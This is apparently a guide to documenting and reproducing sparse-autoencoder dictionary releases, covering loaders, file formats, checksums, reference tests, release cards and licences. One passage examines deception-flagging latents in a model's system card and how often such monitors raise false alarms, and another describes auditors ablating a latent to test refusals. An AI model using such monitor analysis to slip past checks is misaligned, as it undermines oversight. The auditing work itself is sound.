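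After loading, the settings are still available in `sae.cfg`, with the model name, hook name and context length under `sae.cfg.metadata`. They may include values that the loader supplied, so a user who wants to see what the releaser wrote can open `cfg.json` in the repository.

A separate function still returns all three values, but its name is `load_from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity` in SAELens' migration guide and `from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity` in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. A releaser who uses it in example code should check which name the installed version accepts.

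Version 6 also reorganized the training config. Settings specific to the dictionary moved into a nested `sae` section, and each architecture got its own config class, so k became a named setting for TopK instead of an entry in a general list of arguments. The developers removed `hook_layer` because the hook name already contains the layer. New configs can't have conflicting values for the two fields, but older config files still have both.

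Some changes between versions 5 and 6 of the library affect retraining without causing an error. The default bandwidth for JumpReLU training rose from 0.001 to 0.05, and the default starting threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01. If a releaser used both defaults in version 5, a reviewer who follows the same recipe with the version 6 defaults will train with 50 times the bandwidth and 10 times the starting threshold. The decoder bias now always starts at zero, with no option to change it. A config that lists only the settings the releaser changed is therefore incomplete without the library version.

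### The loading snippet on Gemma Scope 2's page

Hugging Face shows this code on the page for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B dictionaries (comments omitted):

```python
sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release = "RELEASE_ID",
    sae_id = "SAE_ID",
)
```

The code can't run as printed on any version, because `RELEASE_ID` and `SAE_ID` are placeholders. The same snippet appears on an unrelated developer's page, so it is probably a template that Hugging Face adds to SAELens repositories.

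The snippet should run on version 6 if it uses real names. According to the migration guide, code that unpacks three values "should still continue to work" but gives a deprecation warning. Such a warning usually means the developers plan to remove the feature, so a later version may reject the code. Assigning the result to a single variable, as in the *Usage Guide*, avoids the problem.

Finding the real names is harder. McDougall and colleagues' example on the same page uses the release `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, whereas the *Usage Guide* uses `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. The page's version matches the repository's folder name, `resid_post`, but SAELens looks up the release name in its registry. The example also has the wrong layer number in its `sae_id`, so a user who copies it may have to correct both names.

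Other published code depends on the old return value. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a LessWrong post announcing dictionaries for Gemma models, adds `[0]` to the call to take the first of the three values. Users of version 6 should delete the `[0]`. The migration guide doesn't mention indexing, though it does cover unpacking.

For Gemma 3, the *Usage Guide* also requires version 3 of TransformerLens, which it describes as a beta whose interface may change. A reviewer can avoid this dependency by loading the model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, reading the activation with a PyTorch hook and passing it to `sae.encode`.

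### EleutherAI's sparsify and dictionary_learning

The sparsify library has no registry of short names. In EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the user gives the repository and the hook point directly:

```python
sae = Sae.load_from_hub(
    "EleutherAI/sae-llama-3-8b-32x", hookpoint="layers.10")
```

This makes it easier to find the source of a dictionary, though the call still doesn't specify a revision. The hook points are PyTorch module names rather than the TransformerLens names that SAELens normally uses.

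A second function, `load_many`, loads a whole collection and sorts it so that `layers.2` comes before `layers.10`. EleutherAI's example then pairs the sorted dictionaries, in order, with the model's list of hidden states. Entry 0 of that list holds the token embeddings, so the pairing is correct only if the collection starts with a dictionary for `embed_tokens` and skips no layers. If the collection started with `layers.0`, every dictionary would get activations from one block too early, and the code would not raise an error.

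The package name is another detail to record. Users install `eai-sparsify` but import `sparsify`, so a requirement that lists only the import name may install a different package.

The dictionary_learning library can load SAELens releases as well as its own files. With `load_from_sae_lens=True`, it takes the same `release` and `sae_id` as SAELens and needs SAELens to be installed. The result also depends on SAELens's registry and version, so a card that recommends loading this way should list both libraries.

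Simple file formats make a release less dependent on any one library. The Rust library candle_mi, for example, reads SAELens-format files and Gemma Scope's NPZ files without Python. If SAELens stopped working, a future reviewer could write a similar loader, provided that the config and the formula were complete.

### Short names and aliases

Because the registry comes with the library, the same short name can download files from a different repository or folder after an SAELens update. The changelog includes "Changed gemma repo to google" and "Fixed pretrained_saes.yaml Gemma 2 paths". Updates can also change how the library handles a dictionary. For example, the entry "handle hook z weirdness better" concerns the joined outputs of the attention heads.

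Some short names are aliases for whichever dictionary fits a rule. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* describes the "canonical" dictionaries as those with an average L0 closest to 100. In one listing of the repository's files, from a proposed change, the folders for layer 4 with 65K latents have average L0 values of 14, 25, 46, 89 and 177, so the canonical dictionary should be the one at 89. If someone later added a dictionary with an L0 of 98, that dictionary would become the canonical one. Any earlier claim about "latent 412 of the canonical dictionary" would then refer to an unrelated latent.

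Google avoids part of this problem by linking to the registry at a particular commit, `a470460`, with the date 22 October 2024. Readers can follow the link to see which file "canonical" meant on that day, but the loading example above the link doesn't pin anything, so what the user gets depends on the installed version of SAELens.

"Canonical" can mean something else in other releases. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by the Hugging Face user dams2005, marks one recommended dictionary per layer as canonical, and each has the lowest final training error for its layer. For layer 23, the canonical dictionary has an L0 of 128, and one with an L0 of 64 is kept for comparison. Google's rule would select the same dictionary, but because its L0 is nearer to 100.

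A release card can use an alias, but it should also give the one file the alias refers to, such as `layer_4/width_65k/average_l0_89`, and the repository's commit hash. Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 6-res-jb* gives the full path behind the short name `6-res-jb`, `jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted/blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`, but the path doesn't identify a revision.

Size labels such as "medium" are aliases too. On the Gemma 3 4B page, the group with the highest L0 starts at 60, but in the Gemma Scope 2 announcement it starts at 90. McDougall and colleagues direct users to the `config.json` saved with each dictionary for the exact L0. A claim about a dictionary should cite that value.

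### Pinning the repository and the libraries

A dictionary's repository needs a commit hash for the same reason as the model's. The loading examples in the *Usage Guide* don't include a revision, but a user can download a fixed revision first and then load it from disk:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download
from sae_lens import SAE

folder = "layer_31/width_163k/topk_128_raw"
path = snapshot_download(
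    "dams2005/olmo-3-7b-think-saes",
    revision="<40-character commit hash>",
    allow_patterns=folder + "/*")
sae = SAE.load_from_disk(path + "/" + folder, device="cpu")
```

This route bypasses the registry. It works directly for files in SAELens's own format, while other formats also need the matching loader.

The library version should be an exact number. "SAELens 6" isn't enough, since 6.1.0, 6.2.0 and 6.3.0 all came out within four days of 6.0.0. A lower limit leaves even more open. *ProbeSAE*, a set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, has this installation command:

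```
pip install torch sae-lens>=5.0.0
```

The limit would allow version 5, but the loading code imports a class specific to JumpReLU, and SAELens introduced separate classes for each architecture in version 6. Version 5.0.0 may be too old. The command also leaves `>` unquoted, which Bash interprets as an instruction to redirect output to a file, so pip receives only the name `sae-lens` without the limit. The *Usage Guide* has the same mistake in its command for the TransformerLens beta, so pip could install the latest stable version instead of the beta that Gemma 3 needs. An exact version, such as `sae-lens==6.3.0`, works without quotation marks.

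Releasers can record every installed package with `pip freeze > requirements.txt`. They should run it in the environment they used for the final loading test, because the training environment may have had older versions. If the two environments differ, the release needs both lists.

Releasers sometimes have to correct files after publication. At the top of its page for the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, Google warns of small labelling issues and says that some SAEs appear twice. Renaming or deleting the affected folders without notice would break existing code. Putting new weights under an old name would be worse, because old code would still run but give different results. It is safer to add the corrected file under a new name, keep the old one, and describe and date the change on the card. Users who pinned a commit can then decide whether to update.

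### Weight formats

PyTorch's traditional format, usually a `.pt` file, uses Python's pickle system, which can run code when the file is loaded. Hugging Face scans such files and lists what they import. The list for the file matt-suncy uploaded to *sparse_autoencoder* includes the developer's own `sparse_autoencoder` package, so a user would need that package as well as PyTorch to load the file normally.

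PyTorch 2.6 made loading safer by accepting only a limited set of object types by default, which stopped some existing files from loading. *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, a dictionary for a model of brain scans, has one such file. The file stores the mean of the activations as a NumPy array, so PyTorch's default loader rejects it with an error. According to the dictionary's page, users can either turn the protection off, which is only reasonable if they trust the file, or add the necessary NumPy types to the list of allowed objects.

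That file is otherwise a good example of what to include. Along with the weights, it has the fixed BatchTopK threshold and the mean and scale for preparing the input. The developers could have kept all of this and avoided the loading error by storing the mean as a PyTorch tensor.

The safetensors format is a better default. It stores named arrays with a short text header, and loading it can't run code. Settings go in a separate JSON file, which people can read without loading the weights. BayesianMonster's *sae_lens_final* repository has this layout, with `cfg.json`, a 151 MB weight file, and a 98.4 kB `sparsity.safetensors`.

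File sizes also allow a quick check of the config. At four bytes per number, the smaller file has room for about 24,600 values, which fits 24,576 latents. The encoder and decoder for an activation with 768 coordinates would then take

2 × 24,576 × 768 × 4 bytes = 150,994,944 bytes

With the biases, the total is 151.1 MB, which matches the size of the weight file. If `cfg.json` listed 49,152 latents, either the config would be wrong or the weights would be in a 16-bit format.

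### Checksums and signatures

A SHA-256 checksum lets a user confirm that a downloaded file is identical to the released one. The releaser can create a list of checksums for the whole release with one command, and the user can check the files against it with `sha256sum -c`. The list should cover the configs as well as the weights, since changing k or the hook name in `cfg.json` can affect the results as much as changing the weights.

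Someone could deliberately alter a dictionary before it reaches an auditor. A matching checksum is weaker evidence against this if it comes from the same repository as the file, because anyone who can replace the file can replace the checksum too. Publishing the checksums in the paper as well gives readers an independent copy. A digital signature also links the file to an identity or an account.

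For each file in version 1.3.0 of EleutherAI's sparsify library, the Python Package Index lists a SHA-256 checksum and a signed statement linking the file to a commit in EleutherAI's GitHub repository and to the automated process that built it. The statement is recorded in a public log run by the Sigstore project. These records cover the library's code but not the dictionaries, which are separate files on Hugging Face and would need their own records.

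Checksums don't show that a dictionary is good or that it came from the stated training run. They can also differ when the weights are the same, because saving the same arrays in another format changes the bytes. After converting OLMo dictionaries to SAELens's format, dams2005 compared the arrays with those in the original training checkpoint and reports a maximum difference of 0.0. Anyone who converts a release can publish this comparison with the checksums of both versions.

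### Reference vectors

Even identical files can give different latents if the library applies them differently. A releaser can make this visible by shipping reference vectors, which are a few inputs together with the correct outputs. For an invented TopK dictionary for GPT-2 with k = 64, one entry might be:

```
text:            "Hello, world!"
token ids:       15496, 11, 995, 0  (no start token added)
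position:        2, counting from 0 (the token " world")
activation:      768 numbers, in reference.safetensors
latents:         16,384 numbers, 64 of them not zero, same file
reconstruction:  768 numbers, same file
cutoff:          0.412, with the next score at 0.371
computed in:     float32 on a CPU, sae-lens 6.3.0
```

The expected numbers for the test should come from the code that trained the dictionary. If the releaser computed them with the public loader, the test would only show that the loader reproduces its own output.

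The release can then include a short test:

```python
ref = load_file("reference.safetensors")
latents = sae.encode(ref["activation"])
assert torch.equal(latents != 0, ref["latents"] != 0)
torch.testing.assert_close(
    latents, ref["latents"], rtol=1e-4, atol=1e-4)
torch.testing.assert_close(
    sae.decode(latents), ref["reconstruction"], rtol=1e-4, atol=1e-4)
```

This test starts from the stored activation, so it runs without the language model and takes seconds. A second test should run the token ids through the model and compare the resulting activation with the stored one. It needs a looser tolerance, because language models often run in 16-bit formats and results vary between devices. A third test compares the tokenizer's output with the token ids. Separate tests help a reviewer find the cause of a failure.

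The choice of tokens matters more than their number. A test that used only token A from the earlier four-latent example would pass with either TopK or JumpReLU. For a JumpReLU dictionary, at least one reference token should have a latent whose score is positive but below its threshold. For a dictionary with scaled inputs, the tokens' activations should have different norms. The first position in a text is a poor choice on its own, because when a start token is added, the activation there is the same for every text.

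For TopK dictionaries, the releaser should also choose tokens with a wide gap at the cutoff. In the record above, the gap is 0.041. Li's result implies that the same latents stay selected if no score changes by more than about 0.02, so small numerical differences won't make the test fail.

A test that only checks whether the code runs is much weaker. For the OLMo release, dams2005 passed 256 real activations from layer 31 through the exported dictionary and confirmed that the reconstructions were finite. The page's example code reads the activation from `hidden_states[32]` and describes it as equivalent to the output of `layers[31]`, where the training activations came from. But layer 31 is the last of OLMo 3 7B's 32 blocks, and in Hugging Face's code for models such as Qwen3, the last entry of `hidden_states` comes after the final norm. If the OLMo code works the same way, users who follow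 the example give the dictionary a rescaled vector. The reconstruction would still be finite, but comparing that vector with a stored activation from the training data would reveal the mismatch immediately.

Reference vectors take up little space. A hundred activations of 2,560 coordinates each, the width of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, take up about 1 MB in float32. The rest of the file stays small too if it stores only the indices and values of the active latents.

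## Assembling the release card, and what to do when data or model are closed

A release card combines the records from the previous sections in one document that people and software can read. General documentation standards cover some of its contents but have no fields for most facts specific to a dictionary.

### What general standards cover

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents about a trained model's intended use, data, scores and limitations. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which are similar documents for datasets. Hugging Face reads a block of metadata at the top of each repository's page. The SPDX AI profile, from a Linux Foundation project, extends the software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a product's components) to AI models. Conferences such as NeurIPS have authors complete a reproducibility checklist.

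| Standard | What it covers | Dictionary facts without a field |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | developer, intended use, data, metrics, limitations | hook point, selection rule, revision of the model that produced the activations |
| Datasheet | origin, contents, processing and distribution of a dataset | context length, packing, skipped tokens, norm cutoff |
| Hugging Face metadata | licence, library, language, datasets, base model | model revision, hook point, k or thresholds, input scaling |
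| SPDX AI profile | suppliers, checksums, licences, hyperparameters, metrics | hook point, folding, skipped tokens |
| NeurIPS checklist | whether readers have some way to reproduce the results | all of the above |

Some of these standards have general fields that could hold the missing facts. SPDX's hyperparameter field accepts any name and value, so one releaser could enter a TopK setting as `k` and another as `l0`. A program comparing the two releases would treat `k` and `l0` as different settings.

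A valid metadata block can also contain very little. On the landing page for Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues filled in only the licence and the library name. Hugging Face warns that metadata is missing from the page for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, a dictionary for Qwen3-8B, but the text on that page gives the selection rule, layer, width, k, learning rate, approximate token count, two interpretability scores and the function that loads the file.

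The NeurIPS guidelines, which *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reproduces, require "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" but don't require authors to release code. They list releasing a model checkpoint as one option. A dictionary's authors could therefore argue that a bare weight file meets the requirement, although a reviewer can't reliably run it.

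No organization appears to have issued a documentation standard for sparse dictionaries as of October 2026. In June, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) called on researchers to develop guidelines for the whole field. It cites MIAME, a list of the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which many journals adopted. Existing conventions for dictionaries are much narrower. Neuronpedia's documentation identifies each SAE by model, layer, description and author, as in `GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB`, but not by revision. A forum post, *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, proposes a standard curve for plotting results.

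A shared format would also help people compare dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that differences in design, evaluation goals and experimental settings make it harder to draw conclusions about how well SAEs work.

### A card in three tiers

The card can have one tier for each thing a reviewer may want to do: run the dictionary, reproduce its scores, or retrain it. The Reproduce tier depends on the Run tier, but the Retrain tier can be complete even if the releaser keeps the weights private.

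Each field needs a status as well as a value, because a blank could mean that the releaser forgot the entry, lost the record or chose not to publish it. A few fields from an invented card show the format:

```yaml
run:
  hook_point:
    status: stated
    value: "output of model.layers[17]"
  start_token_added:
    status: unknown
reproduce:
  delta_loss:
    status: stated
    value: 0.071
retrain:
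  dataset:
    status: withheld
    reason: "licensed text"
    substitute: "scores on a public corpus, listed under reproduce"
```

If a field is "unknown", reviewers know that asking the releaser won't help. If it is "withheld", the releaser should give a reason and, where possible, a substitute. A fourth status, "not applicable", is for fields such as k in a JumpReLU dictionary.

### The card for one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary

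The tables below fill in the card for `layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium`, a residual-stream SAE for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. "Stated" means the fact appears in McDougall and colleagues' technical report or on the page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* repository. "Inferable" means a reader can work it out, usually from the 2024 report on the first Gemma Scope. "Missing" means it appears in none of these documents, although the `config.json` file saved with the dictionary may fill some gaps.

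| Run | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | stated |
| Model revision | – | missing |
| Hook point | residual stream after block 17, counting from 0 | stated |
| Selection rule | JumpReLU, one threshold per latent | stated |
| Nested widths | – | missing |
| Input scaling | none needed, folded into the weights | stated |
| Decoder bias before encoding | none needed, folded into the weights | stated |
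| Tokens to skip | start, end and padding tokens, and the markers that open a user's turn | inferable |
| Chat template and options | – | missing |
| Library | SAELens | stated |
| Library version | – | missing |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | stated |

A reviewer could probably run this dictionary correctly, but they couldn't confirm that they had without knowing the model's revision. The nested widths are missing because McDougall and colleagues mention Matryoshka training only when explaining how they initialized the multi-layer dictionaries. The loss formulas in their report have no nested terms.

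| Reproduce | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation text | pretraining text or conversations | missing |
| Sample | 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens | stated |
| Tokens left out | padding, start and end tokens | stated |
| FVU formula | error divided by the error of always predicting the dataset mean | stated |
| L0 | exact value in `config.json` | stated |
| FVU and delta loss | – | missing |
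| Firing frequency of each latent | – | missing |
| Precision and software versions | – | missing |

It is unclear what text this dictionary was evaluated on. McDougall and colleagues write that the evaluation and training texts both follow the distribution of Gemma 3's pretraining data. That description fits the dictionaries for the base models, but those for the instruction-tuned models were trained further on conversations. The scores are also hard to find. They describe a plot of sparsity against reconstruction for the middle of each Gemma model, but only Gemma 3 1B appears in the plot's caption.

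Other sites sometimes publish a dictionary's scores. For example, Neuronpedia lists a prediction loss of 3.05 with a 2024 Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 2.94 without it, so the delta loss is 0.11.

| Retrain | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | the matching dictionary for the base model | stated |
| User prompts | oasst1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M | stated |
| Gemma's replies, or sampling settings | – | missing |
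| Tokens in fine-tuning | – | missing |
| Text for the base model's dictionary | same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, not public | stated |
| Tokens for the base model's dictionary | 4 billion | inferable |
| Optimizer, learning rate, batch size | Adam, 7 × 10⁻⁵, 4,096 | stated |
| Sparsity warmup | 50,000 steps | stated |
| Form of the sparsity penalty | quadratic, plus a penalty on frequent latents | stated |
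| Penalty weights | – | missing |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | "a select few" dictionaries | missing |
| Shuffling | buckets of about a million activations | inferable |
| Seeds and code commit | – | missing |

Several entries can only be inferred, because McDougall and colleagues describe training in detail only where it differs from the 2024 report. A reader has to compare the two documents to learn that the sparsity warmup grew from 10,000 steps to 50,000 while the batch size stayed at 4,096. When the newer report omits a number, the reader can't tell whether the old value still applies. The number of fine-tuning tokens has no old value, because Google's team didn't fine-tune base-model dictionaries on conversations in 2024. A card avoids this by listing every value, including the unchanged ones.

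The citation section of the repository's page still contains the placeholder "Paper link here", so readers can't use it to find either report. The page also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although according to its introduction these exist only for the 270M and 1B models.

Even stated entries may not be enough for retraining. If n is the number of active latents on a token and T is the target, the printed sparsity penalty is

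λ (2 / T) (n − T)²

McDougall and colleagues say the factor 2/T makes the penalty's gradient roughly match that of the older penalty, λn, when n is about twice the target. But with T = 50 and n = 100, the new penalty has a slope of λ × (2/50) × 2 × 50 = 4λ, while the older one has a slope of λ. A factor of 1/(2T) would give λ. Anyone retraining the dictionary would need the code to see which factor the developers used.

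The "select few" dictionaries went through an extra stage that also penalizes changes in the language model's predictions. Its loss is

(MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The factor α rescales KL to the size of the MSE, so the two count equally when β = 1. McDougall and colleagues don't report which dictionaries got this training or what value of β they used. The extra stage probably lowers delta loss, so a user comparing two layers could mistake a difference in training for a difference between the layers.

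### Gaps in other releases

The Qwen team's card for *Qwen-Scope*'s 131,072-latent dictionaries on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base is stronger on the Run tier. It lists the name and shape of every array and includes a complete script that loads the model, attaches a hook and computes the latents. The card numbers the layers from 0 to 47, while the technical report numbers them from 1 to 48. The script shows which layer is meant because it attaches the hook to `model.model.layers[LAYER]`, which counts from 0. Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base*, a page listing the dictionaries available in SAELens, gives the same location under its TransformerLens and Hugging Face names.

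The other two tiers of the Qwen card are nearly empty. The card has no scores, token count or description of the training text. Only the *Qwen-Scope* report mentions that the developers filtered out activations with very large norms, so someone who relied on the card wouldn't know that the dictionary may fail on first tokens. The script selects the 100 largest scores without applying ReLU, whereas the report describes a "Top-k ReLU". The difference matters only on tokens with fewer than 100 positive scores.

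Researchers who use many releases run into such gaps. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) tabulates 27 pretrained dictionaries for eight language models. The only entry marked "not reported" is the sparsity of the three Pythia-70M dictionaries. But the columns cover only the model, layers, checkpoint, width, hook, architecture and sparsity. None covers the model's revision, the training tokens or the seed, so the table makes the documentation look more complete than it is.

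The sparsity column also mixes different quantities. Of the 27 dictionaries, nine have a measured L0, three have a "nominal" L0, and eight have an L0 without either label. The other seven have no usable L0 in the table. Four of these, the GPT-2 dictionaries, have a penalty coefficient of 8 × 10⁻⁵ instead, which a reader can't convert into a number of active latents without running the dictionary.

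### When the training data are closed

Developers can have good reasons to withhold training text. Their licences may forbid redistribution, the text may contain personal information, or it may show competitors how they built the language model. Developers may still want to train the dictionary on that text, because it resembles what the model learned from. The Qwen team describes its data as in-house and gives no reason for withholding it.

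These reasons don't usually prevent a developer from publishing the number of tokens, context length, approximate mix of languages, filters and order of processing steps. With these details, outsiders could at least train a comparable dictionary on other text. Developers can also publish substitutes for the data.

When the training data is private, the easiest substitute is to publish the dictionary's scores on a public corpus, along with the exact documents used. Outsiders can then check that they have loaded the dictionary correctly and compare it with others. The scores don't show how well the dictionary works on the private text, or which concepts appeared there too rarely for it to learn. The public documents may also be part of the private training data, in which case they aren't a held-out test. A developer can search for overlaps and publish the result, but outsiders can't repeat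 the search.

A releaser can also publish a random sample of the training activations without the text. For Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, a million activations in a 16-bit format take 1,000,000 × 2,560 × 2 bytes, or 5.12 GB. A reviewer can use them to reproduce L0 and FVU on the private distribution without running the language model. The reviewer can't measure delta loss or find out what a latent responds to, since both require the text, and has to trust that the sample is random. If the language model is public, someone may be able to recover text from its activations, so this substitute isn't safe for personal or secret data.

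The most informative substitute is a parallel dictionary trained on open text. Qwen3-Instruct SAE, by He and colleagues, looks like such a substitute for part of *Qwen-Scope*, because its training text is the public FineWeb-Edu. But the two collections differ in much more than their data:

| Qwen3-1.7B dictionaries | *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | base | instruction-tuned |
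| Selection rule | TopK | JumpReLU |
| L0 | 50 or 100 | target of 80 or 160 |
| Width | 32K | 16K or 65K |

For Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues cover only the residual stream at layers 0 to 8. If a *Qwen-Scope* latent had no counterpart in their collection, the private data would be only one of several possible causes.

To isolate the effect of the data, the releaser would need to train a dictionary on open text for at least one layer, using the same recipe and initial weights. Even then, a latent that appears only in the original dictionary could come from the private text or from ordinary variation between training runs. Training another dictionary on the private text with a different seed would show how large that variation is. If the latent behind a safety claim appears in both the original and the open-text dictionary, outsiders can study the open-text version in full, though the latent's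 effects still need checking in the original.

### When the model is closed

Outsiders can do little with a dictionary for a closed model, even if the developer publishes all the dictionary's weights. They can compare its directions with each other, but they can't compute the model activations it takes as input. When the model is closed, the developer usually publishes only findings.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, describes transcripts that staff flagged because a latent for a concept such as deception was unusually active. An outsider can read the published excerpts and judge whether the model's behaviour fits the latent's label. If the model is available through an API, they can also test whether similar tasks produce similar behaviour. But they can't check whether the latent was active, or how often it is active in transcripts where the concept is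 absent.

Outsiders can still question the method, for example by estimating how often it would flag ordinary transcripts. Anthropic set its flagging threshold at the 99th percentile of a calibration set. If that percentile comes from the highest activation in each calibration transcript, each latent flags about 1% of similar transcripts, whatever they contain. With 20 latents that vary independently, the chance that at least one flags an ordinary transcript is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 50 latents, it is about 39%. Longer transcripts also have more chances to reach a high value. A card for closed-model evidence should therefore list the number of latents, the source and length of the calibration transcripts, and the number of transcripts at each stage of filtering.

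Supervised access would let an outsider test the latent itself. Developers can offer it in several forms:

| Access | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Published excerpts with the latent's activation on each token | whether the activations fit the label in those excerpts | whether the excerpts are typical |
| The developer runs texts that the outsider submits | how often the latent fires on new innocent and suspicious texts | whether the developer ran the stated model and dictionary |
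| The outsider works with the weights on the developer's machines | causal effects, control latents, checksums of the files | whether other outsiders would get the same result |

Suppose an auditor submits 300 varied, innocent file searches and the "strategic manipulation" latent stays below its threshold on all of them. Its false-alarm rate on such tasks is then probably below about 1%. If it instead exceeds the threshold on 60 of the 300, the flag alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

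A developer can prepare for such an audit by publishing SHA-256 checksums of the model and dictionary with the system card. An auditor who gets access a year later can then confirm that the files haven't changed. The developer also has to keep the old snapshot and the software that runs it.

### Licences

A dictionary's licence determines whether outsiders may audit it and publish the results. McDougall and colleagues release the Gemma Scope 2 weights under CC-BY-4.0, which allows copying, modification and commercial use as long as users credit the source. The licence doesn't cover Gemma 3, which Google distributes under separate terms.

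The Qwen dictionary's card lists its licence as "other" and links to the licence text. The card also prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" and generating and spreading several kinds of harmful content. Permission ends automatically after a violation, and the project owner has the "right of final interpretation".

These conditions are awkward for a safety auditor. An auditor might set a latent to zero to see whether the model stops refusing harmful requests. This test interferes with the model's capabilities and may produce harmful text. An academic could describe it as scientific research, but a commercial auditor or a company testing its own product might not be sure whether theirs qualifies. The project owner would decide, and could be the party whose claim the auditor is testing.

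A release card should list separate licences for the model, dictionary, code, data and latent labels. If any of these restrict use, the releaser can add an explicit exception for safety testing, including intervening on the model and publishing unfavourable results. Auditors also need permission to share the activations and modified weights that support their findings.

### What full records cost

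A releaser may object that complete records take too much work, especially for a large collection. Gemma 3 4B has 34 blocks, and Google offers SAEs at three sites in every block, with two widths and two sparsity levels. Not counting the wider range offered at four selected layers, that makes 3 × 34 × 2 × 2 = 408 dictionaries for one version of one model, too many to write cards for by hand.

Most entries in the release card are the same for every dictionary in a collection, so the releaser can write them once. The training script has each dictionary's layer, width, seed and hyperparameters in memory and can save them with the weights. Recording them later is much harder because people leave and logs get lost.

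Scoring also takes little compute compared with training. An evaluation on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens uses about 2.1 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 4 billion used to train the smallest dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope. Measuring delta loss requires a separate run of the language model for each dictionary, but L0 and FVU for every layer can be computed from a single run.

Small projects already publish many of these details. *gemma-loupe*, a set of 35 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 4 E2B, lists the model, hook location, width, k, auxiliary loss weight and ID of the excluded start token. It also includes the texts that most strongly activate each latent. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* stores the input scale in every checkpoint and reports 110 million unique training tokens per dictionary. Its card also notes that an earlier version, trained on 50 million tokens, reconstructs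 the model's reasoning text better than the main version.

The objection is stronger for extra seeds, parallel dictionaries and supervised access, which require compute or staff time. He et al. report that training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and a releaser with a small budget may have to choose between more layers and more seeds. A reasonable compromise is to do these checks at one layer, preferably the one that supports the most important claim. If the records for an old dictionary are lost, the releaser can still publish the Run tier and mark the rest "unknown".

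## How a reviewer tests a release, step by step

A reviewer should check the files first and the safety claim last, because a wrong layer or a missing scaling step can make a true claim look false. Between those two checks, the reviewer should test one activation, then its latents, then L0 and FVU on the releaser's text, then delta loss, and then the same scores on the reviewer's own text. If a step fails, the reviewer should find the cause before moving on, because every later result depends on that step.

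### Files and revisions

The reviewer downloads the model and the dictionary at the commit hashes listed on the card, compares every file with the published SHA-256 checksums, and installs the exact library versions. If the card has no hash, the reviewer can record the hash of the version they downloaded and continue, but any later mismatch could come from a changed file.

The library version can affect a reviewer's results as much as the weights do. According to the SAELens release notes (2025), version 6.12.3 of 26 September fixed how the library converts its own older TopK dictionaries when it loads them. A reviewer who loads such a dictionary in version 6.12.2 could see a fault that isn't in the weights. If the card lists a version from before the fix, the reviewer should run both that version and 6.12.3, because the published scores may come from the faulty conversion.

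### One activation and its latents

Next, the reviewer runs the token IDs from the reference record through the model, reads the activation a at the stated hook point, and compares it with the stored vector r. A suitable measure is the relative distance, ‖a − r‖ / ‖r‖. Cosine similarity isn't enough, because it ignores length. If r is the raw activation (30, 40) and a is its scaled version (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 1, but the relative distance is 0.98.

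Relative distance can also be small despite an error if one coordinate is huge. If r is (1000, 3) and a is (1000, −3), the second coordinate has the wrong sign, but the relative distance is only 0.006. The reviewer should therefore choose a token without massive activations, or compare the coordinates one by one.

The reviewer then encodes the stored activation and compares the resulting latents with the stored latents. If they differ, the fault is in the dictionary's files, settings or loading code. If they match but the reviewer's own activation differs from the stored one, the fault is in the model, the text or the hook point.

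If a release has no reference vectors but Neuronpedia hosts the dictionary, the reviewer can use Neuronpedia's pages as a partial substitute. They show a latent's activation on each token of some example texts, and a reviewer using the wrong layer or scale would find it difficult to match a dozen of these values. A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match, because an excerpt may omit earlier text that affected the activations.

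### Setting tolerances

Bal's audit code, published in July 2026, has two standards for reproducing results. On a pinned setup of Ubuntu 24.04 with the CPU build of PyTorch 2.13.0, Bal guarantees byte-identical result files, and an automated job compares their SHA-256 hashes after every code change. On any other machine, Bal guarantees agreement to within one part in 10,000, and to within 1 for counts that depend on a close cutoff.

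Bal added the looser standard after the same code gave different hashes on different runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digit. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Fixing the number of threads and an optimizer setting made the results repeatable on the pinned setup. The Windows and Linux builds of PyTorch 2.13.0 still gave different results because they are built with different compilers and maths libraries, and no setting can remove that difference.

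A difference in the last digit of a score can also change how many features pass a test. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 18 features passed Bal's recovery test on Linux and 19 on Windows, although the continuous scores agreed to four decimal places. The counts for the well-trained dictionary never changed, so Bal allows the count to differ by 1 only for the degraded one.

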